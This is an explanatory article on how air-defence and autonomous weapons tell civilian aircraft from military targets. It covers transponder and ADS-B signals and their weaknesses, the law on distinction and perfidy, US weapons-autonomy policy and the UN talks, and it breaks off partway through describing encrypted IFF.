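# Telling civilian aircraft from military targets: transponders, identification and the limits of sensing in autonomous weapons

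## What a weapon has to decide about an aircraft

Air defence means finding aircraft and missiles that threaten a city, a ship or an army, and stopping them, mostly with guided missiles, guns and fighter aircraft. Airliners, light aircraft, rescue helicopters and the defender's own jets use the same sky as enemy bombers and drones, and an anti-aircraft missile can bring down any of them. So before anyone fires, someone has to work out what the aircraft is, a step militaries call identification.

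Military crews have mistaken airliners for military targets and shot them down. The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf in 1988, killing 290 people. A Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298, and an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 outside Tehran in 2020, killing 176. In each case, people decided to fire. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, so the people who build and activate it have to decide beforehand what will count as an enemy aircraft.

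### From first echo to interception

An engagement usually starts with radar. The antenna sends out a radio pulse and the receiver times the echo. The pulse travels out and back at the speed of light, *c*, so an echo that arrives after time *t* comes from a distance of *ct*/2. An echo from 100 km away takes about two-thirds of a millisecond to arrive. The direction of the beam gives the bearing. Many air-defence radars also measure the angle above the horizon, which together with distance gives height. A shift in the echo's frequency gives the speed towards or away from the radar.

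A single echo could come from a flock of birds or a patch of rain, so software looks for successive echoes that fit one moving object. It joins these into a track, which records the object's position, height, speed and heading over time and is the basis for every later step in the engagement.

A track does not show an aircraft's type, owner or purpose. The US Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft is a modified Boeing 737, and at cruising height it can produce much the same track as the airliner. Knowing the type would not settle who owns the aircraft, because Russia and Ukraine both fly the Su-27 fighter. The purpose can also be unclear, since a jet heading towards a base may be attacking it or coming home to land.

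Identification assigns the track to a class. The crew or the software then judges how dangerous the aircraft is and how soon it could do harm. Someone with authority gives permission to fire under rules of engagement, the standing orders that set when a force may shoot. A launcher fires the missile, which steers towards the aircraft on commands from the ground or with its own seeker, and a fuze sets off the warhead close by. Depending on the design, the crew may still be able to divert or destroy the missile during those last seconds, or may have no control over it after launch.

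The time available to decide depends mostly on where the radar first detects the aircraft. In an example with round numbers, a battery must hit an incoming aircraft at least 20 km away with a missile that averages 1,000 metres per second, so it must fire 20 seconds before the aircraft reaches that distance. An aircraft first detected at 100 km and flying straight in at 250 metres per second, about an airliner's speed, takes 320 seconds to get there, which leaves five minutes to decide. If the same aircraft flies 30 metres above flat ground, the curve of the earth hides it from a 10-metre-high antenna until it is about 36 km away, which leaves a little over forty seconds.

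### Friend, neutral, hostile, unknown

Armed forces label tracks differently, but they mainly use four classes. A *friend* belongs to one's own side or its allies. A *neutral* aircraft supports neither side, and an airliner on a scheduled flight is normally classed as neutral. A *hostile* aircraft is one that the evidence, or a commander's declared criteria, identifies as the enemy's. *Unknown* means that the evidence supports none of these. NATO's scheme has finer grades, such as "pending" for a track nobody has assessed yet and "suspect" for one that may be hostile.

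Unknown is the most misused of the four categories. An aircraft is unknown when the defender doesn't have enough evidence to classify it, which can happen because its radio failed, two radars disagree or nobody has had time to look. Treating unknown as a mild form of hostile counts missing information as evidence against the aircraft. This is one way a civilian or friendly aircraft gets wrongly classed as an enemy, an error called a false hostile.

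Even a correct label does not decide whether anyone may shoot. "Not friendly", "military" and "lawful target" are separate findings, and each needs its own evidence. None of the aircraft in this table is friendly to the defender:

| Aircraft | Military? | Lawful target in an armed conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy fighter on a combat mission | Yes | Yes |
| Enemy country's airliner on a scheduled flight | No | No |
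| Enemy air force helicopter used only to evacuate the wounded | Yes | Generally no |
| Military transport of a country outside the war | Yes | No, unless it joins in |
| Airliner carrying the enemy's troops to the front | By use, though not by type | Probably, if expected civilian harm is not excessive |

The second and last rows could describe the same Boeing on different days. Sensors outside the aircraft can't identify who is on board, so only intelligence or the aircraft's behavior can distinguish the two cases.

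Defenders have three kinds of evidence about what an aircraft is. *Cooperative identification* uses a signal the aircraft sends, either an encrypted military reply or the code or broadcast from a civilian transponder, the radio that tells air traffic control which flight it is. *Non-cooperative identification* uses what sensors can observe without the aircraft's help, such as fine structure in the radar echo, the sound of the engines, or a camera image. *Procedural identification* compares the aircraft's track with published air routes, filed flight plans, and the corridors and heights a commander has assigned to friendly pilots. An aircraft climbing out of a civilian airport on an airway at the minute a timetable predicts is very likely the scheduled flight, but if that flight is running an hour late, the same comparison makes it look less like a civilian aircraft.

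### What the law requires before an attack

The central rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct operations only against military objectives. Article 52 defines a military objective as an object that makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A computer's classification of an aircraft as "hostile" does not establish that the aircraft meets either condition.

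Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Under Article 52, if there is doubt whether an object "normally dedicated to civilian purposes" is serving the enemy's military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not.

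These texts fit an unidentified track imperfectly. The presumption in Article 52 applies when an object is already recognised as normally civilian and the doubt is about how it is being used. A defender looking at an unidentified radar track does not yet know whether the aircraft is normally civilian. The duty to verify covers that earlier question, but only as far as is "feasible", which states commonly read as what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations. Fewer checks are feasible in forty seconds than in five minutes. The United Kingdom also declared, on ratifying, that it applies the presumption about persons only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information, and that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops.

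The Protocol also has a gap over water, because Article 49 confines this part of it mainly to fighting that may affect civilians on land and leaves the other law of sea and air warfare unchanged. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57 calls for "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses.

The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the Protocol, but much of it binds them anyway as customary law, the rules that states follow in practice out of a sense of legal obligation. A 2005 study of customary law by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, lists distinction, the duty to verify targets and the duty to call off a mistaken attack as binding on all states. The presumption in cases of doubt is less firmly established. The US Department of Defense denied for years that customary law included such a presumption,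 then revised its Law of War Manual in July 2023 to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, the founding treaty of civil aviation, specifically protects civil aircraft. Members of the International Civil Aviation Organization added it after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, killing 269 people. Under it, states must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight and must not endanger the people on board when intercepting them. In 1996 the UN Security Council treated the article as codifying customary law, so a state that never ratified it cannot easily claim to be exempt. The article leaves states' rights under the UN Charter untouched, including self-defence, and lawyers still disagree about what that permits against a hijacked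 airliner. Another article of the Convention preserves states' freedom of action in war, so wartime protection rests mainly on Additional Protocol I and customary law.

### Who selects the target

Weapons differ in how much of this a person decides. In the simplest arrangement, an operator picks a track and fires at it, and the missile may then home in by itself on the target the operator chose. In a second arrangement, the system picks the target and fires unless a supervising operator intervenes. Other weapons select and attack targets with nobody able to intervene. Some air-defence systems can work in more than one of these ways, and the crew switches between them with a setting.

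US policy classifies weapons by whether the weapon or a human operator selects the targets. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09) took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a version from November 2012. The older version, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted it at the time, defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". The 2023 text keeps that definition almost word for word. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An *operator-supervised* weapon selects its own targets while an operator monitors it and can halt it, and the directive still counts it as autonomous.

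That last choice seems right for air defence. A supervisor with forty seconds left to judge a track that the software has already marked hostile can veto the attack, but may have no independent evidence on which to base that decision.

The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised systems that defend a manned base or ship against sudden or massed attack are exempt from that review if they target equipment rather than people, and this exemption covers much of air defence. The people who authorise or operate any of these weapons must still do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, according to the department's article *DOD Updates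 Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023).

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The deadline fell on 3 September, so a revised text may have replaced the 2023 definitions. CSIS wants the definition to cover the whole chain of sensors, software and launchers as a weapon in its own right. This matters for aircraft because the program that labels a track may run on a network far from the missile that acts on the label. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, written while the update was pending, favours tightening the existing categories, which people routinely mix up, over replacing them.

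### The talks in Geneva

The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in a primer for the US Congress that there is no internationally agreed definition of autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes them, much as the American definition does, as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The ICRC adds that users will probably not know who or what such a weapon will strike, or when and where. Using a battery to guard one airfield limits where it can strike, but the other unknowns remain.

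States have argued about autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked under a mandate on "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), with the instrument's legal nature left open. In August 2026, the ICRC praised the draft elements in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) for reflecting areas where states' views had converged. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

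The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which closed on 21 November 2026, was an opportunity to begin treaty negotiations based on those elements, as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed. Farge (2026) reported for Reuters, in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as "supporting or open to" a binding instrument, which is slightly weaker than wanting one. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law already governs the technology.

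Negotiators spent the final night on the wording of the mandate. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the drafts for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. The mandate was first to negotiate a binding protocol. By about two in the morning, it was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

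The experts therefore have 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that it might fall short. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Farge also reported that some observers and former military officers thought states should be ready to consider a process outside the convention, where a single objection could not stop it.

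## How civilian aircraft announce themselves, and what the signal proves

Primary radar detects echoes from anything that reflects radio waves and can't tell one flight from another. Air traffic controllers therefore also use secondary radar, in which a ground station sends a coded interrogation and a transponder on the aircraft sends a coded reply. The idea came from military identification equipment of the Second World War. Civil aviation began using the military frequencies and message formats in the early 1950s, according to *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (US Congress, Office of Technology Assessment, 1993), and a 1960 collision over New York that killed 136 people sped up their adoption. Airliners and fighters still use the same two frequencies, 1030 MHz for interrogations and 1090 MHz for replies.

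### A four-digit code

As its antenna turns, the station sends out pairs of short pulses. The gap between the two pulses tells the transponder which information to send. A gap of 8 microseconds calls for the aircraft's identity code (Mode A), and a gap of 21 microseconds calls for its height (Mode C). The transponder replies after a fixed delay of 3 microseconds, so if the reply reaches the station a time Δ*T* after the interrogation, the distance is

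*c*(Δ*T* − 3 µs)/2.

A reply that arrives after 670 microseconds comes from about 100 km away. The direction the antenna is pointing gives the bearing, as with an ordinary radar echo.

The reply begins and ends with a framing pulse. Between the two are twelve slots, and in each slot the transponder either sends a pulse or doesn't, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 possible codes. Pilots and controllers write a code as four digits from 0 to 7, called A, B, C and D. Three pulses make up each digit, worth 1, 2 and 4, and the transponder sends them in a shuffled order. Here is one reply, with 1 for a pulse and 0 for a gap:

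| C1 | A1 | C2 | A2 | C4 | A4 | B1 | D1 | B2 | D2 | B4 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All three A pulses are present, so A = 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. The B pulses present are worth 1 and 4, so B = 5. There are no C or D pulses, so both of those digits are 0. The code is therefore 7500, the worldwide code for a hijacking. 7600 means radio failure, and 7700 means any other emergency. If noise wiped out the A4 pulse, the same reply would read 3500, a code that a controller might give to any flight. Mode A has no built-in check for such errors, so radars check for the same code in several consecutive replies.

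Most codes can't be matched to a flight without the controllers' list of that day's code assignments. Military aircraft also reply to Mode A, which their crews call Mode 3, so a four-digit code alone does not prove that an aircraft is civilian.

### A permanent address and a broadcast

Modes A and C work poorly in busy skies because every transponder in the beam replies at once. A reply lasts about 20 microseconds, so replies from two aircraft on the same bearing overlap if their distances from the radar differ by less than about 3 km. Mode S (for "select") fixes this by giving each aircraft a permanent 24-bit address, one of nearly 16.8 million, so that a radar can interrogate one aircraft at a time. The country that registers the aircraft assigns the address.

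Mode S transponders can also transmit without an interrogation. In ADS-B, short for automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast, the aircraft works out its own position from navigation satellites and broadcasts it about twice a second to anyone with a receiver. Each message has 112 bits:

| Bits | Field | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Format | The number 17 for a normal ADS-B message |
| 6–8 | Capability | What the transponder can do, and in some cases whether the aircraft is airborne |
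| 9–32 | Address | The aircraft's 24-bit address |
| 33–88 | Message | A 5-bit type number, then 51 bits of data: position and height, speed, or call sign |
| 89–112 | Parity | Check bits computed from the other 88 |

In a position message, 12 of the 51 data bits give the height, 17 give the latitude and 17 the longitude. Seventeen bits are too few to specify a position anywhere on earth to within a few metres, so the message gives only the aircraft's position within a zone that spans about 6 degrees of latitude. Aircraft alternate between two slightly different zone sizes, and a receiver that has one message of each kind can work out which zone the aircraft is in. The result is accurate to about 5 metres, provided the position from satellite navigation was correct.

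The parity bits are the remainder from a division in which each bit is subtracted without borrowing. In a shortened example, the message is 1101 and the divisor is 1011. The transmitter adds three zeros to the end of the message, divides, and replaces the zeros with the remainder, 001, to send 1101001. The receiver divides all seven bits by 1011, gets zero and accepts the message. If interference flips the second bit, the receiver gets 111 and rejects the message. But anyone who wants to send 1001 can do the same division, get 110 and transmit 1001110, which the receiver will also accept.

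The real check works the same way with a longer divisor. Random bits pass about once in 16.8 million tries, but a deliberately false message with correctly computed parity always passes. Anyone can compute that parity, because the divisor is in the published standard and the calculation uses no secret. Longo, Ratto and colleagues (*Unknown Target*, 2026) point out that the related collision-avoidance system, which relies on the same signals, has no authentication or encryption either.

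### What a weapon could do with the signal

An air-defence weapon with a 1090 MHz receiver could pick up these broadcasts without transmitting anything. A decoded message on its own proves only that some transmitter within range sent it. To establish more, the software has to match the message to a radar track. It first adjusts both to the same instant, because an airliner travels 125 metres in half a second. It then compares position, height, speed and heading over several updates.

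| Check | What agreement adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reported position against the radar track | A solid object is flying where the message puts it | Whether that object sent the message |
| Measured direction or arrival time of the signal | The transmitter is on that object or very close to it | Whose transmitter it is |
| Address against the aircraft register | The registered type could fly at this speed and height | Whether the address belongs to a similar aircraft somewhere else |
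| Flight plan and route | Controllers were expecting this flight here at this time | Whether this is the aircraft that filed the plan |
| Track back to take-off | It left from a civilian airport | What it is carrying, and for whom |

The second check, which people tend to leave out, is to measure the direction a transponder's signal comes from, without relying on the position the aircraft reports. Astronomers have used it for years, because some telescopes shine a laser into the sky and US rules require them to avoid dazzling pilots. *A Radio System for Avoiding Illuminating Aircraft with a Laser Beam* (Coles, Murphy and colleagues, 2009) describes two antennas on a telescope in New Mexico, one with a wide beam and one with a narrow beam, both pointing along the laser. The ratio of the power they receive depends on the transponder's angle from the centre of the beam and hardly at all on its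 distance or strength. If the aircraft comes within about 17 degrees of the centre, a shutter blocks the laser.

A network of receivers can also compare a signal's arrival times, since each microsecond of difference corresponds to 300 metres of path. This requires several widely spaced sites with accurate clocks, so a single mobile launcher couldn't do it. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) also cautions that such cross-checks depend heavily on where the receivers are.

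The last two checks in the table need a live connection to civilian air traffic control, and in a war the telephone line to the control centre may be the first thing lost. A civilian aircraft can also fail these checks because it left late or diverted around a storm.

### How the signal goes missing or goes wrong

Some civilian aircraft carry no transponder. According to Coles and colleagues, US rules effectively require transponders on all commercial aircraft and most private ones. The exceptions include many gliders, balloons and old light aircraft without an engine-driven electrical system. An electrical failure can also stop an airliner from transmitting, and a ridge between the aircraft and the receiver blocks the signal.

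Moskowitz, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) report in *ADS-B Authentication* that the 1090 MHz channel is close to saturation in some parts of the world, causing some messages to be lost. Old-style replies can also arrive with undetected errors. In one set of 110 collision warnings that Longo and colleagues studied, four gave an object's height as 2,500 feet while the others gave 2,300, and the researchers suspect corrupted bits.

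A transponder can also send the wrong code. On 30 June 2026, an Airbus A320 bound for Tel Aviv sent the hijacking code with no hijacker on board. Bulgarian fighters intercepted and escorted it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Fighter jets scrambled as Tel Aviv-bound flight triggers false hijack alarm* (2026). Israel also scrambled two jets, though its military gave lost communication as the reason. Bulgaria's transport ministry blamed a faulty transponder, while an airport official said the operator had blamed the pilot. Either could have caused the false alarm, since code 7500 is only a few turns of a knob from any other code. The fighters let both governments look at the aircraft before deciding what to do, an option a missile battery doesn't have.

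Interference with satellite navigation is the weakness in the broadcast position that has grown most. Jamming drowns out the satellites' weak signals, while spoofing replaces them with false ones, so the aircraft computes and broadcasts a wrong position. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) describes a rapid rise since 2022 in the share of flights reporting interference from north-eastern Europe to the Mediterranean, with other hotspots over Myanmar, the South China Sea and the India–Pakistan border.

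ADS-B messages include indicators of position quality. Park, Lee and Son (2026), in *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks*, tested whether these indicators reveal false positions, using 607 million reports from the skies around Korea between December 2025 and February 2026. They first picked out reports that implied a speed above 650 metres per second. For each suspect report, they then drew a smooth curve through the same aircraft's neighbouring reports, leaving out the suspect one, and kept the suspect report only if it lay unusually far from both the curve and the report just before it. The second step matters because volunteers run many of the receivers, and a bad clock also produces impossible speeds.

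The researchers found 250 clusters of bad positions, involving 817 aircraft, during the five weeks in which an official notice warned pilots about satellite navigation there, and none in the four weeks before. Of the 3,065 bad positions in those five weeks, more than 99 per cent carried quality indicators good enough to meet the US minimum. On 5 January, the reported positions of six of the 14 aircraft passing through one area south of Seoul jumped off their tracks. The other eight aircraft were unaffected, perhaps because they had different equipment.

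The 99 per cent applies only to sudden jumps. It doesn't cover positions that drift too slowly to reach the speed threshold, or aircraft that lose their satellite fix altogether. Even so, the figure is a problem for any weapon that relies on the indicators. Suppose interference moves an airliner's reported position by 30 km. The operator's screen now shows a signal with no echo under it and, 30 km away, an echo with no signal. The operator would probably take the signal for a false aircraft and the echo for an intruder that isn't broadcasting, when both come from the airliner. Active interrogation can resolve this, because the radar measures the range and bearing of the reply without using satellites, and a Mode S reply contains the same address as the broadcast.

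Standards bodies are considering another message that aircraft would use to report interference as they encounter it. RTCA, which writes American avionics standards, and its European counterpart EUROCAE had not yet agreed on what the message should contain when they met in February (RTCA, 2026). Adding it would also require changes to international standards.

### False signals, and the slow work on authentication

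On 1 March 2025 the collision-avoidance systems of airliners approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington began to warn of another aircraft just above them. Over three hours, eight crews reported automatic orders to descend, and three broke off their landings. None of the pilots on the recordings saw anything, and the control tower had no traffic there. Longo and colleagues reconstructed the events from public recordings and reproduced a similar effect in the laboratory, and they think someone did it deliberately. Members of Congress, after a briefing by the Federal Aviation Administration, said the agency's analysis had traced the interference to counter-drone equipment that the Secret Service was using near the approach path. That explanation may well be right, but it is hardly more reassuring for a weapon designer, since it would mean that one piece of defensive equipment had accidentally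 caused eight certified avionics systems to detect an aircraft that did not exist.

Radar would have exposed that phantom, as it did in the control tower. But a receiver needs some proof of who is transmitting to detect a real aircraft using a false identity. *CABBA* (2023) proposed a way to add such proof to ADS-B, arguing that no earlier cryptographic scheme both worked with existing receivers and fit within the available bandwidth. The August 2026 draft by Moskowitz and colleagues builds on that proposal.

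Under the draft, the transponder generates a chain of secret keys before each flight. Anyone can check a new key against an older one, but nobody can work out the next. Each message carries a 28-bit tag computed with the current key. A short time later the transponder broadcasts that key, and receivers use it to recompute the tags on the messages they have stored. By then receivers no longer accept new messages tagged with that key, so a forger can't use it. Certificates issued under each state's authority tie the chain of keys to a particular aircraft. The air traffic authority can also sign the chain, which would let a battery confirm that the flight has permission to be there. The transponder encodes the extra data in the phase of its existing radio signal, so it doesn't need to transmit more often.

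None of this is in service. The draft is labelled a work in progress, and RTCA and EUROCAE heard a presentation on a related European proposal at the February meeting but did not adopt it. Satellite navigation is further along. Europe's Galileo system began operational authentication of its navigation messages in July 2025, using the same delayed-key method (*TBRD*, 2025).

Even a finished system would prove only that the transmitter holds a key issued for that aircraft. An airliner with a corrupted satellite position would authenticate the corrupted position. States issue the certificates, so a state that wanted to pass off a bomber as an airliner could give the bomber a genuine certificate.

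### Military aircraft under civilian names

Military pilots often fly with their transponders off, even in airspace they share with airliners. The Chicago Convention generally doesn't govern military aircraft, but it requires states to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they make rules for their military aircraft. China's armed forces usually fly their drones without any signal.

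Between August 2025 and February 2026, a large Chinese military drone made at least 23 flights, most of them over the South China Sea, while transmitting the addresses of other aircraft. Reuters found this by investigating flight-tracking data, in a report carried by the Taipei Times (2026). The drone, which analysts identified as a Wing Loong 2, mostly appeared as an Ilyushin-62 cargo jet belonging to a Belarusian airline. On one flight it first appeared as a British Typhoon fighter, then went through three more identities in about 20 minutes. On 18 November the real Ilyushin took off near Belarus for Tehran while the drone was flying under its address.

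The analysts whom Reuters interviewed doubted that this would fully fool military radars, and the checks described earlier suggest why. One address appearing in two places at once is an obvious contradiction. A propeller-driven drone also flies at less than half the cruising speed of a four-engined jet, and this one spent hours tracing geometric patterns over the sea. But a defender who accepted the address without making these comparisons would have logged a cargo flight.

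China has accused the United States of the same trick. Lawfare described two cases from September 2020 in which American military aircraft reportedly used addresses belonging to a Malaysian and a Philippine civilian aircraft, and Liu reported Beijing's count of at least 100 such flights that year. The allegations came from a Chinese think tank and the Chinese foreign ministry. The practice also endangers the aircraft whose address is borrowed, because a defender who has been fooled once may not believe that address the next time.

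Disguise can also extend to an aircraft's markings, route and passengers. Cooper's *In 1987, a Secret Iraqi Warplane Struck an American Frigate* reports that in 1986 Iraqi intelligence sent a Falcon 50 business jet in Iraqi Airways markings along a commercial route to Mumbai, carrying three fighter pilots dressed as wealthy businessmen. One of them photographed the Iranian oil terminal at Sirri from about 30 km away, and Iraqi jets bombed it soon afterwards. Cooper writes that this success inspired Iraq to have a Falcon 50 fitted with the radar of a Mirage F1 fighter and two Exocet anti-ship missiles, and that this aircraft attacked the American frigate USS Stark on 17 May 1987, killing 37 sailors.

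The official American finding is that a Mirage attacked the Stark. MiGFlug's *Nobody Agrees What Attacked the Stark* (2026) notes that the ship's crew detected a Mirage's radar, but the Mirage version that Iraq used for these attacks could carry only one Exocet, and two hit the ship. A converted Falcon would account for both facts, and Iraqi television showed such an aircraft in 1989, so the Falcon is plausible but not established. Even if it was a Falcon, its civilian shape probably mattered little, because it was dark, the crew had known for an hour that an Iraqi military aircraft was coming south, and the aircraft fired the first missile from about 40 km away. The photographic flight of 1986 is the better warning. It used a real business jet with a civilian registration on an ordinary route, and it would have passed every check in the table above.

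### When disguise becomes a war crime

On 2 September 2025 a US aircraft attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said was smuggling drugs, killing 11 people. In January 2026 American news organisations reported that the aircraft had been disguised as a civilian plane. Savage, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *US attacked narco-boat with aircraft that looked like a civilian plane*, reported for the New York Times that it had no military markings, carried its weapons inside the fuselage and flew low enough for the people on the boat to see it. Its transponder, however, was sending a military identity.

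Several officials confirmed the civilian paint to The Washington Post, whose report ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. plane used in boat strike was made to look like civilian* (2026). A source in ABC News' *Painted plane used in 1st military strike in Caribbean* (2026) also confirmed the Air Force signal. All three reports relied on unnamed people, and nobody has officially identified the aircraft. The Pentagon replied that it uses "standard and nonstandard aircraft" and reviews each for compliance with the law of war, but it did not deny the reports. Human Rights Watch's *New Questions on September US Boat Strike* (2026) took the reports as a sign that internal safeguards were eroding.

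The legal question is whether disguising a military aircraft as a civilian one is perfidy. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by leading him to believe that the law protects him, or requires him to protect someone else, with the intent to betray that belief. The article lists pretending to be a civilian as an example. Camouflage, decoys and false information are lawful ruses because they mislead the enemy without exploiting his respect for the law. Senator Markwayne Mullin defended the Caribbean aircraft by saying that the military camouflages its planes all the time. But airline-style paint differs from grey camouflage because it gives people who see the aircraft a reason not to worry, rather than making it harder to see.

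Several experts on the law of war told the New York Times that the transponder signal made no difference, because the people on the boat probably could not receive it. That seems right, since perfidy depends on what the victims could perceive. But the boat apparently turned back after its crew saw the aircraft, so they may not have felt very safe. The ban on perfidy also applies only in armed conflict, and many lawyers deny that there was one with drug gangs. If they are right, the killings fall under ordinary law, and several call them murder.

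A spy flight that transmits another aircraft's address is usually not perfidy, since it doesn't kill, injure or capture anyone. A bomber that transmits an airliner's address to get past a missile battery and then kills the battery's crew is a much clearer case of perfidy. The San Remo Manual, an influential but non-binding restatement of the law of naval warfare written by a group of experts in 1994, goes further and prohibits military aircraft from ever feigning civilian status.

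### Signals for medical aircraft

An air ambulance that belongs to a military force has a different problem. It is a military aircraft and may answer like one, yet the law protects it while it does only medical work. Medical aircraft are supposed to carry the red cross, red crescent or red crystal on their upper, lower and side surfaces, which helps only someone close enough to see it. An annex to the Protocol therefore adds three signals:

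- a flashing blue light, which no other aircraft may use, ideally at 60 to 100 flashes a minute
- a radio call, made up of the international urgency signal "pan-pan" and the word "medical", followed by details such as the call sign, position and route
- a secondary-radar code reserved for medical aircraft

Only the radar code would be of much use to a weapon firing at 50 km. The parties to a conflict have to set that code, together or separately, and tell the other side, whereas a code like 7500 is fixed. Under the Protocol, a medical aircraft needs the enemy's prior consent to be protected over territory that the enemy controls. Near the front, it flies at its own risk without an agreement, though anyone who recognises it must still respect it. An autonomous weapon could store the agreed code, flight plan and time as a reason not to fire, provided that somebody passes them to the battery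 before the aircraft takes off.

### Should a civilian transponder stop a weapon from firing?

One simple rule would be never to fire on anything with a civilian transponder. Iran Air Flight 655, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 were all transmitting civilian signals when missiles hit them, and 764 people died. The crew of the Vincennes received the civilian code, as Norsk Luftvern's *Blue-on-Blue Air Defence Coordination Challenges* recounts, but also gave weight to a military one. This rule, built into a launcher with a receiver that could match the signal to the target, would have stopped all three launches.

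The telescope laser is a working example of such a rule. Any transponder signal from too near the beam closes the shutter for five seconds, whatever code it carries, and so does a fault in the detector's power supply. By 2024 the method had removed the need for human aircraft spotters at American observatories, according to the *US Adaptive Optics Roadmap to Achieve Astro2020* (2024). But a needless closure loses only five seconds of observing, and nobody gains anything by faking an aircraft over a telescope.

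Over a battlefield, an enemy has much to gain from a false civilian signal. If a rule gave complete immunity to any aircraft sending one, an enemy would fit transponders to bombers and attack drones. After the first successful attack, the defenders would switch the rule off, leaving real airliners worse off than before. The ban on perfidy might deter some states from this, but it wouldn't protect the battery. The rule is also hard to write. Many military aircraft can reply in Modes A, C and S, and some do so when they share the sky with airliners, so "has a civilian transponder" would cover an enemy transport carrying paratroopers if its pilot had left the transponder on.

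The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out in 1993 that any system which clearly marks all civilian aircraft also marks the military ones by default, because people will assume that a silent aircraft is military. It thought this might be an unavoidable consequence of protecting airliners. It is fair enough for military pilots to bear this risk, but the assumption also endangers gliders, old Cessnas and airliners with dead transponders. The rule itself doesn't cover silent aircraft, so a designer would have to make sure that the software treats them as unknown rather than military.

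A transponder signal is a much better reason to hold fire if it must also match a radar track, come from the right direction and fit the registered aircraft type. A transponder bolted to a cruise missile would fail these checks at once, and so would the Chinese drone. The checks would not catch an enemy flying a real business jet on a real route, as Iraq did in 1986. That aircraft becomes a threat when it turns off the route. At 250 metres per second, a jet that leaves an airway 30 km from the target arrives in two minutes.

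Two minutes is short, but it gives a person time to decide. The version worth building therefore applies to the weapon's autonomous mode. The software may never fire by itself at a track that passes the checks, and only a human commander with other evidence, such as a sudden dive towards the base or a visual report from a fighter pilot, can authorise firing. An enemy that passes the checks could still gain the seconds the commander takes to decide. Where an airway passes too close to a base to allow that time, the defender has to move the airway or close it.

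## Military friend-or-foe systems, and why silence does not mean enemy

Armed forces protect their own aircraft with identification friend or foe (IFF), in which both the question and the reply depend on secret keys that only friendly forces are supposed to hold. They can't use a civilian transponder signal for this because an enemy could copy it.

Early identification friend-or-foe (IFF) systems used no secret codes. In 1937 British engineers ran a wire along the fuselage of a few test aircraft and switched it on and off in a regular pattern, so that the echo on a radar screen grew and shrank. This worked for single aircraft, but the patterns from a group would have run together. Two years later the US Navy got a similar effect from metal rods turning on top of a destroyer. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, a 1993 study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), notes that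 an enemy could easily have copied the rods.

### The encrypted exchange

Mode 4 is the encrypted part of the older Western system. When a radar detects an aircraft, an interrogator sends a challenge signal along the radar beam. The signal starts with four timing pulses, followed by up to 32 data pulses that the interrogator has encrypted with the current key. The aircraft's transponder uses its own copy of the key to check whether a friendly interrogator could have produced that pattern, and does not reply if the check fails.

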